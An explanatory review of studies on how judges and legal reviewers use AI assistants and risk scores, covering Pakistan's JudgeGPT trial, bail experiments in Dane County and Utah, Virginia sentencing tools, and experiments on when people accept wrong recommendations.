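The hardest requirement for the students was to establish that the company had sued in time. A case meets this requirement only if the complaint gives the date of the defendant's last payment, evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date, and the company filed within four years of it. In one file, the assistant quoted page 2 of the complaint, which gave the date as December 4, 2022. A reviewer still needs to check whether the account records agree. If the records showed a last payment in March 2019 and the company had sued in June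 2023, the claim would be three months too late.

Converted into counts, the results that Worledge and colleagues report for this requirement are:

| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 204 | 159 (78%) | 177 (87%) | 180 (88%) |
| Wrong | 45 | 27 | 24 |
| Defective cases accepted, out of 32 | 3 | not reported | 1 |
| Sound cases rejected, out of 172 | 42 | not reported | 23 |

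Students with the assistant made 47% fewer errors on this requirement, mostly because they wrongly rejected 19 fewer sound cases from companies. They also caught two more defective cases. This gain in accuracy may not carry over to a court that hardly ever rejects a case.

The researchers also tried to measure over-reliance. They could not know what each student would have decided alone, so they compared two students who had reviewed the same case, one with the assistant and one without. If the assistant wrongly recommended "Satisfied", the student with it agreed, and the student without it correctly answered "Not Satisfied", that counted as over-reliance. They counted appropriate reliance when the assistant was right, the student with it agreed, and the student without it was wrong. The method is reasonable on average, but some of the cases it counts will just reflect one student being more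 careful than the other.

By this measure, over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and the gains from appropriate reliance were larger. Students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but checking its work introduced new errors. On the payment date, the assistant made 27 errors and the students using it made 24. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's errors here, as they did overall, then at most 13 of their own errors came from following it, and at least 11 came from overruling it when it was right.

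The time savings depended on the type of question. Students saved 34% of their time on the payment date and about 30% on three other requirements that involve searching several pages for a particular fact. They saved 18% on the chain of title, where the reviewer must reason through a series of sales of the debt, and 7% on the defendant's agreement to the debt, which is usually in one place, but neither saving was statistically significant. An assistant seems to help most when finding the answer takes much longer than checking it.

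### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total. The researchers worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes.

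JudgeGPT also uses RAG. For each question, it retrieves the ten best-matching passages, each about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Footnotes in its answer open those passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases from the material supplied. Unlike the Default Assistant, JudgeGPT has no separate step that checks quotes against the source before the judge sees them.

Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, argues that letting a model search and verify its sources does more to prevent hallucinations than making the model more intelligent. But the team has not reported how often JudgeGPT hallucinates, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. One judge in the trial, whose caseload has not fallen below 1,000 in more than a decade, told the magazine that research that used to take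 hours now takes one prompt. The judge asks for "the crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it.

The researchers assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT with targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practice in using the tool and checking its sources. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. The last group could use other chatbots, and 55% of those who answered the later survey said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares a specialised tool and training with what judges were already doing, which often included AI.

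Targeted training greatly increased use. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had sent more than 200 prompts each, over four times as many as those who took the general course. Use later declined, from 692 active accounts in March 2025 to 234 out of more than 1,500 in May 2026.

The three groups are less comparable than their random assignment suggests. According to the trial's registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the researchers randomised 979 judges in February 2024 and another 580 that October, after interest in the tool had spread. Everyone in the two smaller groups came from the October intake, but only 218 of the 1,197 judges in the largest group did. The October volunteers rated their workloads lower than the February judges did and were less confident in their legal research. When Mehmood and colleagues compared only judges from the October intake, targeted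 training raised the share who said they used AI frequently by about 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. With all the judges included, the rise was 13 points.

### The additional cases

Official records give the number of cases resolved by each district in each year, but not by each judge. The researchers therefore calculated what share of a district's judges belonged to the first 487 to receive JudgeGPT and targeted training, in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024 than their own past record and the national trend would predict. Leaving out adjustments for staffing, the model is:

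cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + 9,239 × share of judges trained

In the median district, the share was about 20%, so the estimated gain is about 1,848 cases a year (9,239 × 0.20), or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases. The estimate stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out. David Autor, an economist at MIT, called the gain credible in the article that Telkom University reposted.

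Judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training did not report working longer hours on research or administration, and their workload ratings stayed at about 7 out of 10. The tool may still have made each case easier if they were resolving more cases in the same hours.

The size of the gain is doubtful for several reasons. The study randomly chose which volunteers received the tool first, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Districts with many keen judges would tend to have a higher share of trained judges, and might have sped up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues describe controls for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers. The records also cover only one year after the training began, and that year was unusual because cases closed nationally rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. The model fully removes that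 jump only if it affected all districts equally.

The published data also appear to contain an error. The summary statistics give a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the researchers used the same values to calculate their estimate of 1,848 cases, the estimate would not mean what they say it does.

The implied gain per judge is also surprisingly large. The researchers convert their estimate into 38.5 additional cases a month for each trained judge, an increase of a third over the usual 115. For 487 judges, that would be about 225,000 additional cases a year. But all users together had only about 60,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March and December 2024, so each conversation would have to account for nearly four additional cases. Judges can reuse a good template in many cases, and the training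 may have helped them even when they were not using the tool. Still, the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate. The researchers' calculation that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50 depends on the same figure, and on courts employing fewer judges as a result.

### What the judges asked for

JudgeGPT's conversation logs give an unusually direct view of how judges use such a tool. The researchers had an AI model classify each judge's requests from the prompts alone. Nearly 60% of the requests were for information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to carry out a task, such as correcting the grammar of a judgment.

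Another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive AI delegation, in which the judge asks the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning, or write the opinion, giving it little beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a business that may have belonged to their late father and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether someone accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

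This does not mean that JudgeGPT decided a fifth of the cases, because a judge may have asked out of curiosity or to test a view already formed, and may have ignored the answer. The researchers also collected written opinions from many of the judges. They have not reported comparing these with the conversations, which could show how often the tool's answer ended up in the ruling.

Targeted training shifted use towards improving text and summarising documents, and away from open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely and answers take longer to verify. It also lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation, according to the article reposted by Telkom University. But trained judges sent more than four times as many prompts, so unless that proportion fell by over three-quarters, they inappropriately delegated more decisions in total. A court that trains its judges to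 use an assistant well should expect them to use it more, including for tasks the training warns against.

### What counts as a correct ruling

Even the Los Angeles answer key was less certain than it sounds. On the requirement about the payment date, the people who prepared it agreed with one another 88% of the time before the majority vote. Much of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most cases meet the requirement. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

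κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With p_o at 0.88 and p_e at about 0.70, κ is 0.60, so the reviewers achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Taking the majority of three answers makes the key more reliable. But the students with the assistant also scored 88% on this requirement, so some of their remaining errors may be errors in the key.

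Still, anyone who doubts an entry in the key can check the payment date in the file. Pakistan's district records don't allow a similar check, because they show that a court closed a case but not whether it decided the case correctly. The records also combine trained judges with untrained ones, who made up about four-fifths of judges in the median district.

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals as evidence of quality. Appeals averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the estimated rate was lower by less than 0.2 per 1,000 at median exposure to the tool. This fall was not statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. Still, the result suggests that the courts did not start issuing large numbers of rulings that the losing side thought worth appealing.

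An appeal depends on more than whether a ruling is wrong. The losing party also has to know that they can appeal, be able to afford it, and think it worth the delay. Most of the people with defective judgments against them in Los Angeles had never responded to the lawsuit, so few of those errors would have shown up in appeal figures. An assistant could also reduce appeals by making a wrong decision sound more convincing. Reversals by a higher court would be better evidence, but Pakistani appeals may take years, and the researchers did not yet have those results.

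They also used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, to compare pairs of opinions written by the same judge before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. The difference was only borderline significant, and the analysis covered just 259 judges, who had chosen which opinions to submit as part of their course. The length and readability of the opinions did not clearly change.

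The grading may seem circular, since an AI model judged opinions that another may have helped to write. As a check, two experienced Pakistani lawyers judged 90 of the same pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model about as often (70.6% of the time) as they agreed with each other (73.0%). The lawyers and the model saw only the opinions, not the case files, so they could assess the clarity of the writing and the reasoning but not whether the judge had overlooked a document or misunderstood a witness. As the law professor John Zeleznikow remarked in the article reposted by Telkom University, it is unclear whether "the quality of justice is better".

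Researchers could partly assess the accuracy of ordinary judgments by checking whether each cited case exists and supports the point, and whether the facts in the opinion match the record. These checks would catch many of the mistakes an assistant is likely to introduce, and would take far less time than deciding the case again. They would not settle which witness the judge should have believed or how long a sentence should be, because competent judges can read the same file with equal care and still disagree on such questions.

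Together, the two studies are good evidence for using assistants to find a date or an amount in a long file and show the reviewer where it is. They provide little direct evidence on contested judgments, even though some Pakistani judges asked for help with them. The next trials will also focus on errors that someone can verify. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of the Default Assistant at the Los Angeles court, and Stanford University (2026) has announced trials there of AI error checks in eviction cases. For disputes with no agreed answer, a trial could give the same file to several judges, some with an assistant's recommendation and some without. It could measure how much the recommendation changed their decisions, but not whether the decisions improved.

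## How far do judges follow algorithmic risk scores?

Bail decisions are easier to check for correctness than most rulings. American courts have given judges risk scores since long before chatbots existed, so research on these scores is the longest record of how judges respond to algorithmic advice. It includes randomised trials with real defendants.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) came out of a project funded by the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures and completed in 2013. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), its designers wanted a score that would work anywhere in the United States without an interview with the defendant. They therefore used only the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. Points for these factors add up to one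 score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime.

A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns these results into a recommendation about bail and supervision. The PSA is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to fit its laws, resources and tolerance of risk. A judge who rejects the recommendation may therefore accept the prediction but disagree with the local policy. The judge gets a printout of the scores, the facts they are based on and the recommendation, and is free to ignore all of it.

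### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at hearings after arrest from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At these hearings, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. The court gave the judge the PSA printout in a randomly selected half of the cases.

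Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in September 2025, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. A single judge decided them all. The researchers could work out the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The counts come from a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

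| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Disagreement | | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The 30.1% is how often the judge and the formula differed in hearings without the printout. It can be mistaken for the rate at which the judge rejected the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar mistake when they write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Based on the counts, the correct figure is 75.5%.

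Seeing the printout therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Without it, the judge and the formula would have disagreed in about 30% of cases, so the printout removed a little under a fifth of those disagreements.

When the recommendation and the judge's decision disagreed, the recommendation was harsher about seven times out of ten. Yet the printout hardly changed the share of people who got cash bail (25.2% without it and 25.6% with it), though it did change who got it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results from the whole trial. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the printout reduced the share released on a signature bond from 58% to 45%. Most of the others got cash bail of $500 or less.

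### Errors that nobody can observe

A judge setting bail can err by releasing somebody who then reoffends, or by demanding cash bail from somebody who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. In these studies, reoffending means being arrested or cited by police for a new offence. Researchers can count only the first kind of error, because nobody sees what a person held on cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

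Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. People given cash bail might not have behaved like released people with the same score, since the judge may have set bail because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court.

Random assignment offers a way around the problem. For either half of the trial, define four shares of all defendants:

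- R: released, and did not reoffend (observed)
- M: released, and reoffended (observed)
- B: given cash bail, but would not have reoffended if released (not observed)
- N: would not reoffend if released, whatever the judge decided (not observed)

Everyone in N was either released or given cash bail, so N = R + B, and therefore B = N − R. The judge's error rate is:

E = M + B = M + N − R

Nobody knows N. But because chance decided which cases came with a printout, N is the same in both halves, apart from random variation. Using 1 for the half with the printout and 0 for the half without it:

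E₁ − E₀ = (M₁ + N − R₁) − (M₀ + N − R₀) = (M₁ − M₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

The unknown N cancels, and everything left is observable.

Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants (the numbers here are invented). Without the printout, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 reoffend. With it, the judge again releases 750, but 620 stay out of trouble and 130 reoffend. Mistaken releases therefore fall by 20. Needless cash bail also falls by 20, because both halves have the same number of harmless defendants and 20 more of them went free. Together, errors fall by 40 in 1,000, or four percentage points. The total number of errors is still unknown, because it depends on how many defendants were harmless. If 700 were, needless bail fell from 100 cases to 80, and if 800 were, it fell from 200 to 180.

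The method assumes that the printout affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues argue that defendants did not know whether the judge had a score. But according to Danser and colleagues, the prosecution and defence lawyers also received the printout, so some defendants may have heard about it. The assumption probably still holds, as it is hard to see why learning of a score would make somebody reoffend. However, some of the 5.6-point shift may be due to lawyers using the score in their arguments.

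### More agreement, but no fewer errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's overall error rate or in either kind of error. In the final results, new arrests followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

The printout can affect decisions without changing the overall error rate. This analysis has only two options, so whenever the printout changed the judge's decision, it either corrected a mistake or caused one. If it changed about 5.6% of decisions and the error rate stayed level, then roughly half of the changes were for the worse, which would be about 27 cases of over-reliance in the strict sense among the 948. The number is rough, because both estimates are uncertain and the judge may sometimes have moved away from a recommendation.

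Danser and colleagues give two best guesses about why the results were disappointing. The first is that the PSA did poorly at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail.

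The second explanation could account for the unchanged number of arrests, but not for the unchanged error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if that person would also reoffend after paying bail. A better score could therefore have reduced errors even if bail deterred nobody, so the weak predictions are the more likely reason the judge's error rate did not improve.

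Other American scores don't predict much better. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

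### The score and the language model on their own

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. They could calculate only a range, because the formula would have released some people to whom the judge gave cash bail, and the outcomes of those releases are unknown.

Even so, the formula alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. Whether it is worse overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. With new arrests as the outcome, the judge clearly did better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. If the two are equally bad, the overall comparison is inconclusive, although the formula would have made more errors in total for non-white defendants. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and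 the formula did not clearly do better at any of them.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail. But they gave it only the facts that go into the PSA, and nothing the judge learned at the hearing. The result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

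A better formula might make better bail decisions than judges do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, using the model's rankings instead could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. These reductions depend on courts following the model, but the Dane County judge mostly did not change decisions in response to the PSA.

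### When a judge sees the score only half the time

A trial that gives a judge the score in every second case may not show what would happen if the judge had it every time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that judges like to treat cases consistently. A judge who doesn't get the score in half the cases might ignore it in the other half, and the trial would then underestimate the score's influence.

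In one of their models, the judge's chance of accepting a contrary recommendation is b + a × s, where s is the share of past cases that came with a score. If b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, a judge who sees scores in half the cases will accept 40% of contrary recommendations, while one who always sees them will accept 60%. The trial would then detect only two-thirds of the full effect.

The trial could also overestimate the effect of full use if judges have a limited capacity to act on warnings, because showing more scores would produce more warnings and make judges less responsive to each one. The researchers who ran the trial tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect this problem because it shuffled the order of cases without changing the share that came with a score.

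This is a model of how judges might behave, and Raji and Liu have no direct evidence that the Dane County judge behaved this way. They propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do, but this would require many more than one judge.

### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, suggests that the direction of the disagreement depends on the court. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases there, again with the PSA provided at random. Judges in these counties decide without a hearing, after reading the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn explanation by the arresting officer, and any criminal history they choose to look up.

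The Utah judges were much harsher than the formula. Without the PSA, they imposed cash bail where the formula recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, and released people where it recommended stricter terms in 5.0%. With the PSA, these figures were 46.1% and 5.6%. Agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, about as much as in Dane County. In Utah, though, the advice made judges more lenient, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%.

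In Utah, the judge never sees the defendant, and the officer's statement is almost the only information the judge has that the formula lacks. This makes it less convincing to defend judges who override the score, as is often done, by saying they can see things it leaves out. Judges there disagree with the score more than half the time, which looks more like a difference over how cautious to be.

Imai and colleagues also question what counts as a correct decision. They sort defendants into four types: those who would not reoffend whether released or given cash bail, those who would reoffend only if released, those who would reoffend only after cash bail (perhaps because they lost a job while in jail), and those who would reoffend in both cases. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct for the last type, although bail does not stop them from reoffending. Imai and colleagues find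 that whether judges do better with or without the PSA depends on how harmful one considers bail, crime and unnecessary harshness to be. The more harmful cash bail is assumed to be, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. For many other combinations of these judgments, the data are inconclusive.

### Who gets the benefit of a low score

Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in the state for drug offences, fraud and larceny. When the tool recommended an alternative such as probation, low-risk offenders were 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% more likely for fraud and 6% more likely for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average.

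Black offenders benefited less than white offenders. Judges punished both groups about equally harshly on the basis of the risk scores alone, according to Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study. But when the tool recommended an alternative punishment, judges declined it more often for Black offenders. Black offenders received alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. So even identical scores can widen a racial gap when judges use them selectively. The recommendations did, however, narrow the existing gap between men and women.

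Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also studied Virginia's score, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report similar findings from their work. Judges often overrode the recommendations. Departures towards leniency were associated with the offender's age, marital status and employment, while Black offenders received longer sentences than their scores suggested. In the Dane County trial, which has a stronger design, the researchers found no change in racial fairness. But the trial tested bail decisions in one county, so it does not rule out selective use elsewhere.

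The two Virginia studies disagree about reoffending. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces it, because about 14% of offenders reoffended when judge and tool both chose an alternative, against 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration despite the recommendation. That comparison runs into the problem that random assignment solved in Dane County. Judges may have locked up exactly those people who seemed riskier than their scores, and those people might have reoffended more often under any sentence. (Incarceration may also have made some of them worse, and the two explanations are hard to separate.)

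Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests instead that following every recommendation would have led to fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. Their estimate has a related weakness, because they assume that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. So the evidence that the score reduced incarceration is stronger than the evidence on how full compliance would affect crime.

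### What a high agreement rate can hide

Prison officials in Catalonia assess the risk that inmates pose with a tool called RisCanvi, which has since become the model for laboratory experiments on how people take advice. The officials reportedly disagreed with its rating only 3.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the Dane County judge, so they appear to accept its ratings with little scrutiny.

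A high rate of agreement may reflect the tool's influence, but it also includes cases in which the officials would have reached the same rating alone. If they would have agreed with the tool in 96% of cases without seeing it, then seeing it raised agreement by only 0.8 points, to 96.8%. That removed a fifth of the 4 points of disagreement, much the same share as in Dane County. If they would have agreed in only 90% of cases, the tool removed 6.8 of the 10 points of disagreement, more than three times that share.

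Staff working without the tool would be expected to agree with its ratings often if most inmates fall into the same risk category. High agreement would be even less surprising if the same staff supply the answers used to calculate the ratings, because the ratings would then already reflect their opinions.

Even a large influence would not prove over-reliance, because the officials may have changed their answers mostly when the tool was right. To find out, researchers would need ratings that officials made before seeing the tool's, and some record of what the inmates later did. A low agreement rate does not prove good judgment either, because in Virginia some of the disagreement with the tool disadvantaged Black offenders.

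### From scores to written reasons

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on them. They draw heavily on evidence from Dane County, but also cite Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool's recommendations lost influence over time. Growing dependence on the tool would probably have made the recommendations more influential.

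Evidence from the wider literature is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts with risk tools had lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). They call this reduction small, but it would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The trials suggest that risk scores have modest effects on judges' decisions. They can't rule out over-reliance, because the Dane County figures could include a fair number of wrong changes offset by right ones. The evidence does count against the stronger fear that judges will defer to any machine that offers a decision.

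Much of this reassurance may not apply to language-model assistants. The review excludes tools that draft documents, and there are good reasons to expect judges to treat these tools differently. One is that rejecting a draft ruling takes more effort than rejecting a bail recommendation, because the judge has to write a new ruling instead of just choosing the other option.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Good overrides thus seem to depend on relevant facts outside the score. A judge who uses a risk score can still find those facts in the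 file, but an assistant that summarises the file may leave them out.

Bail judges also decide the same question repeatedly and have firm habits, which may be why risk scores influence them so little. An AI assistant might influence a judge more on an unfamiliar point of law, where the judge may have no settled view.

Written reasons could also protect judges by giving them something to check. A judge can check little in a score of 5 out of 6, but may notice when a draft cites the wrong clause. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Law students reviewing debt cases with quotations in front of them caught most of their assistant's errors, while Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers usually followed the chatbot's wrong answers when it explained them confidently. Neither experiment tested judges, and their results may differ as much because of the task as because of the reasons given.

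Courts could use the Dane County design to measure how much an AI assistant influences judges. The assistant would recommend an outcome in every case, and the court would show the recommendation to the judge in a random half. If rulings matched the recommendation more often in that half, the difference would measure the assistant's influence, even for disputes with no agreed answer. The trial would have to be large. The Dane County study needed 1,891 cases to measure a shift of 5.6 points to within about four points either way, and its judges only had to choose between two kinds of bail.

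## When do people accept a wrong recommendation?

In a hypothetical case, a builder sues a customer for the cost of extra work, under a contract that required written notice of any such claim by March 5. The judge's AI assistant recommends dismissing the claim because the builder's letter is dated March 12. The assistant has missed a March 3 email on page 410 of the file that also counts as notice.

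The judge reads the recommendation before the file and so starts from the view that the notice was late. Because of this, the judge looks up the date of the letter instead of asking how else the builder might have given notice. The letter is indeed dated March 12, so the judge stops checking. The judge then adopts the assistant's reasoning in the ruling, which never mentions the email. An appeal court that read only the ruling would find nothing wrong with it.

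A recommendation can be wrong even when every fact the judge checked is true. Researchers have run fairly direct tests of the effect of seeing the advice first, including tests with legal material. They know less about how advice influences the way people search a real case file.

### Judging guilt from testimony

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments on the order in which people judge a case and receive advice. In the first, 150 lay participants in Spain each read about three crimes (a homicide, threats and a trespass), with seven witness statements per case. The statements in a case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. The researchers knew which way the statements pointed from other volunteers' earlier ratings.

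Participants also saw a rating of the defendant's probability of guilt, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had invented the ratings, which were right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. They did not tell participants how often the system was wrong.

One group saw the AI system's rating first and had to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The AI system's ratings were always high or low, so anyone who neither accepted a wrong rating nor gave the right answer must have chosen "medium".

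| | Rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Case with the wrong rating** | | |
| Own judgment correct | 28 (37%) | 49 (66%) |
| Correct with the rating on screen | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 15 | 10 |
| Chose "medium" with the rating on screen | 35 | 32 |
| **Two cases with correct ratings** | | |
| Own judgment correct in both | 48 (63%) | 26 (35%) |

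People who had already seen the wrong rating were 37% accurate in their own judgments, compared with 66% for people who had not. The rating was no longer on the screen when they made those judgments, so it still influenced them after it disappeared. Agudo and colleagues did not test whether it would also affect people's judgments of new cases once they no longer had the tool.

Deciding first did not stop people from abandoning correct answers. Of the 74 who decided first, 49 had the right answer before they saw the AI system's wrong rating and only 32 had it afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgment. No more than ten of them can have accepted the AI system's answer, and the others moved to "medium". A strict count of over-reliance would leave out those who moved to "medium" because they never accepted the recommendation, though it seems to have led them to give up a correct view.

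How much a small shift in the judge's view matters depends on the standard of proof. A criminal judge must acquit if there is real doubt, so a wrong suggestion of guilt that raises the judge's estimate of the likelihood of guilt only from "low" to "medium" should still end in an acquittal. But a wrong suggestion of innocence that lowers the estimate from "high" to "medium" could free a guilty defendant. In a civil case, the judge decides which side is more likely to be right, so a shift to the middle could make either party lose.

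The rating may not have caused all of the change in participants' judgments. No group judged the same case twice without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much participants would have changed their judgments anyway. Participants also had some reason to trust the rating, since the system had been right twice before.

### Does early advice do more harm than good?

Early advice also helped when it was right. In the two cases with correct ratings, 63% of those who saw the rating first got both right, against 35% of those who judged alone. If success in the two cases was independent, these figures correspond to about 79% and 59% per case. On that assumption, correct advice raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points per case, while wrong advice lowered it by 29. With two correct ratings for every wrong one, people who saw the rating first would have averaged about 1.96 correct judgments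 out of three, compared with 1.85 for people judging alone. By this rough calculation, the first experiment gives little reason to prefer either order overall.

The second experiment was less favourable to early advice. Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and gave them nine cases each. Three of the nine ratings were wrong, but the first was always correct. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements to make the right verdict obvious. Participants gave their own ratings of the probability of guilt, from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

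When the rating was wrong and the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged first averaged 18.1, and people who had seen the rating averaged 28.2. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Wrong advice therefore moved judgments by nine or ten points, though the average judgment still favored the correct answer. Correct advice moved judgments only two to four points toward the correct answer. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, but the combined test found an effect.

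The results probably differed because the evidence was so clear that people hardly needed help. Correct advice could add little to judgments that were already good, but wrong advice could still make them worse. If this explanation is right, early advice is less worthwhile for a judge facing a familiar question than for one facing an unfamiliar question, who has more to gain but is also less likely to notice a mistake.

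Only a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted any of the three wrong ratings. About 30% of each group judged all three cases correctly with the rating on screen, and again there was no significant difference between the groups. Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice had again made the people who decided first less accurate. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. Participants gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but confirmed or modified the rating on the three-point one, so their scores before and after the advice are hard to compare.

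Green and Chen's bail experiments seem more encouraging about having people decide before they see an algorithm's assessment. Agudo and colleagues describe one from 2019 in which participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made an estimate, saw the assessment and then answered again were the most accurate, ahead of both those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw one.

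The two sets of results are compatible. Green and Chen's comparison combined the algorithm's right and wrong assessments, while Agudo and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong. People who decide first may gain accuracy on average from a second opinion and still lose accuracy when that opinion is wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, also cited by Agudo and colleagues, participants chose ingredients with fewer carbohydrates. Those who answered before seeing the AI system's suggestion followed wrong suggestions less often, but they still followed some.

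Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide, the AI system should point out possible mistakes, and another person or a committee should settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement. A busy court could afford a committee only if disagreements were fairly rare.

### Error rates, time and prior beliefs

The effect of order is often hard to separate from the effects of other conditions. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also on legal material, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could change their answer. Few did, but the researchers had also told them that the program was right 68% of the time. Agudo and colleagues suspect that answering first and knowing the error rate both contributed, but the experiment cannot show how much each did because it never varied them separately.

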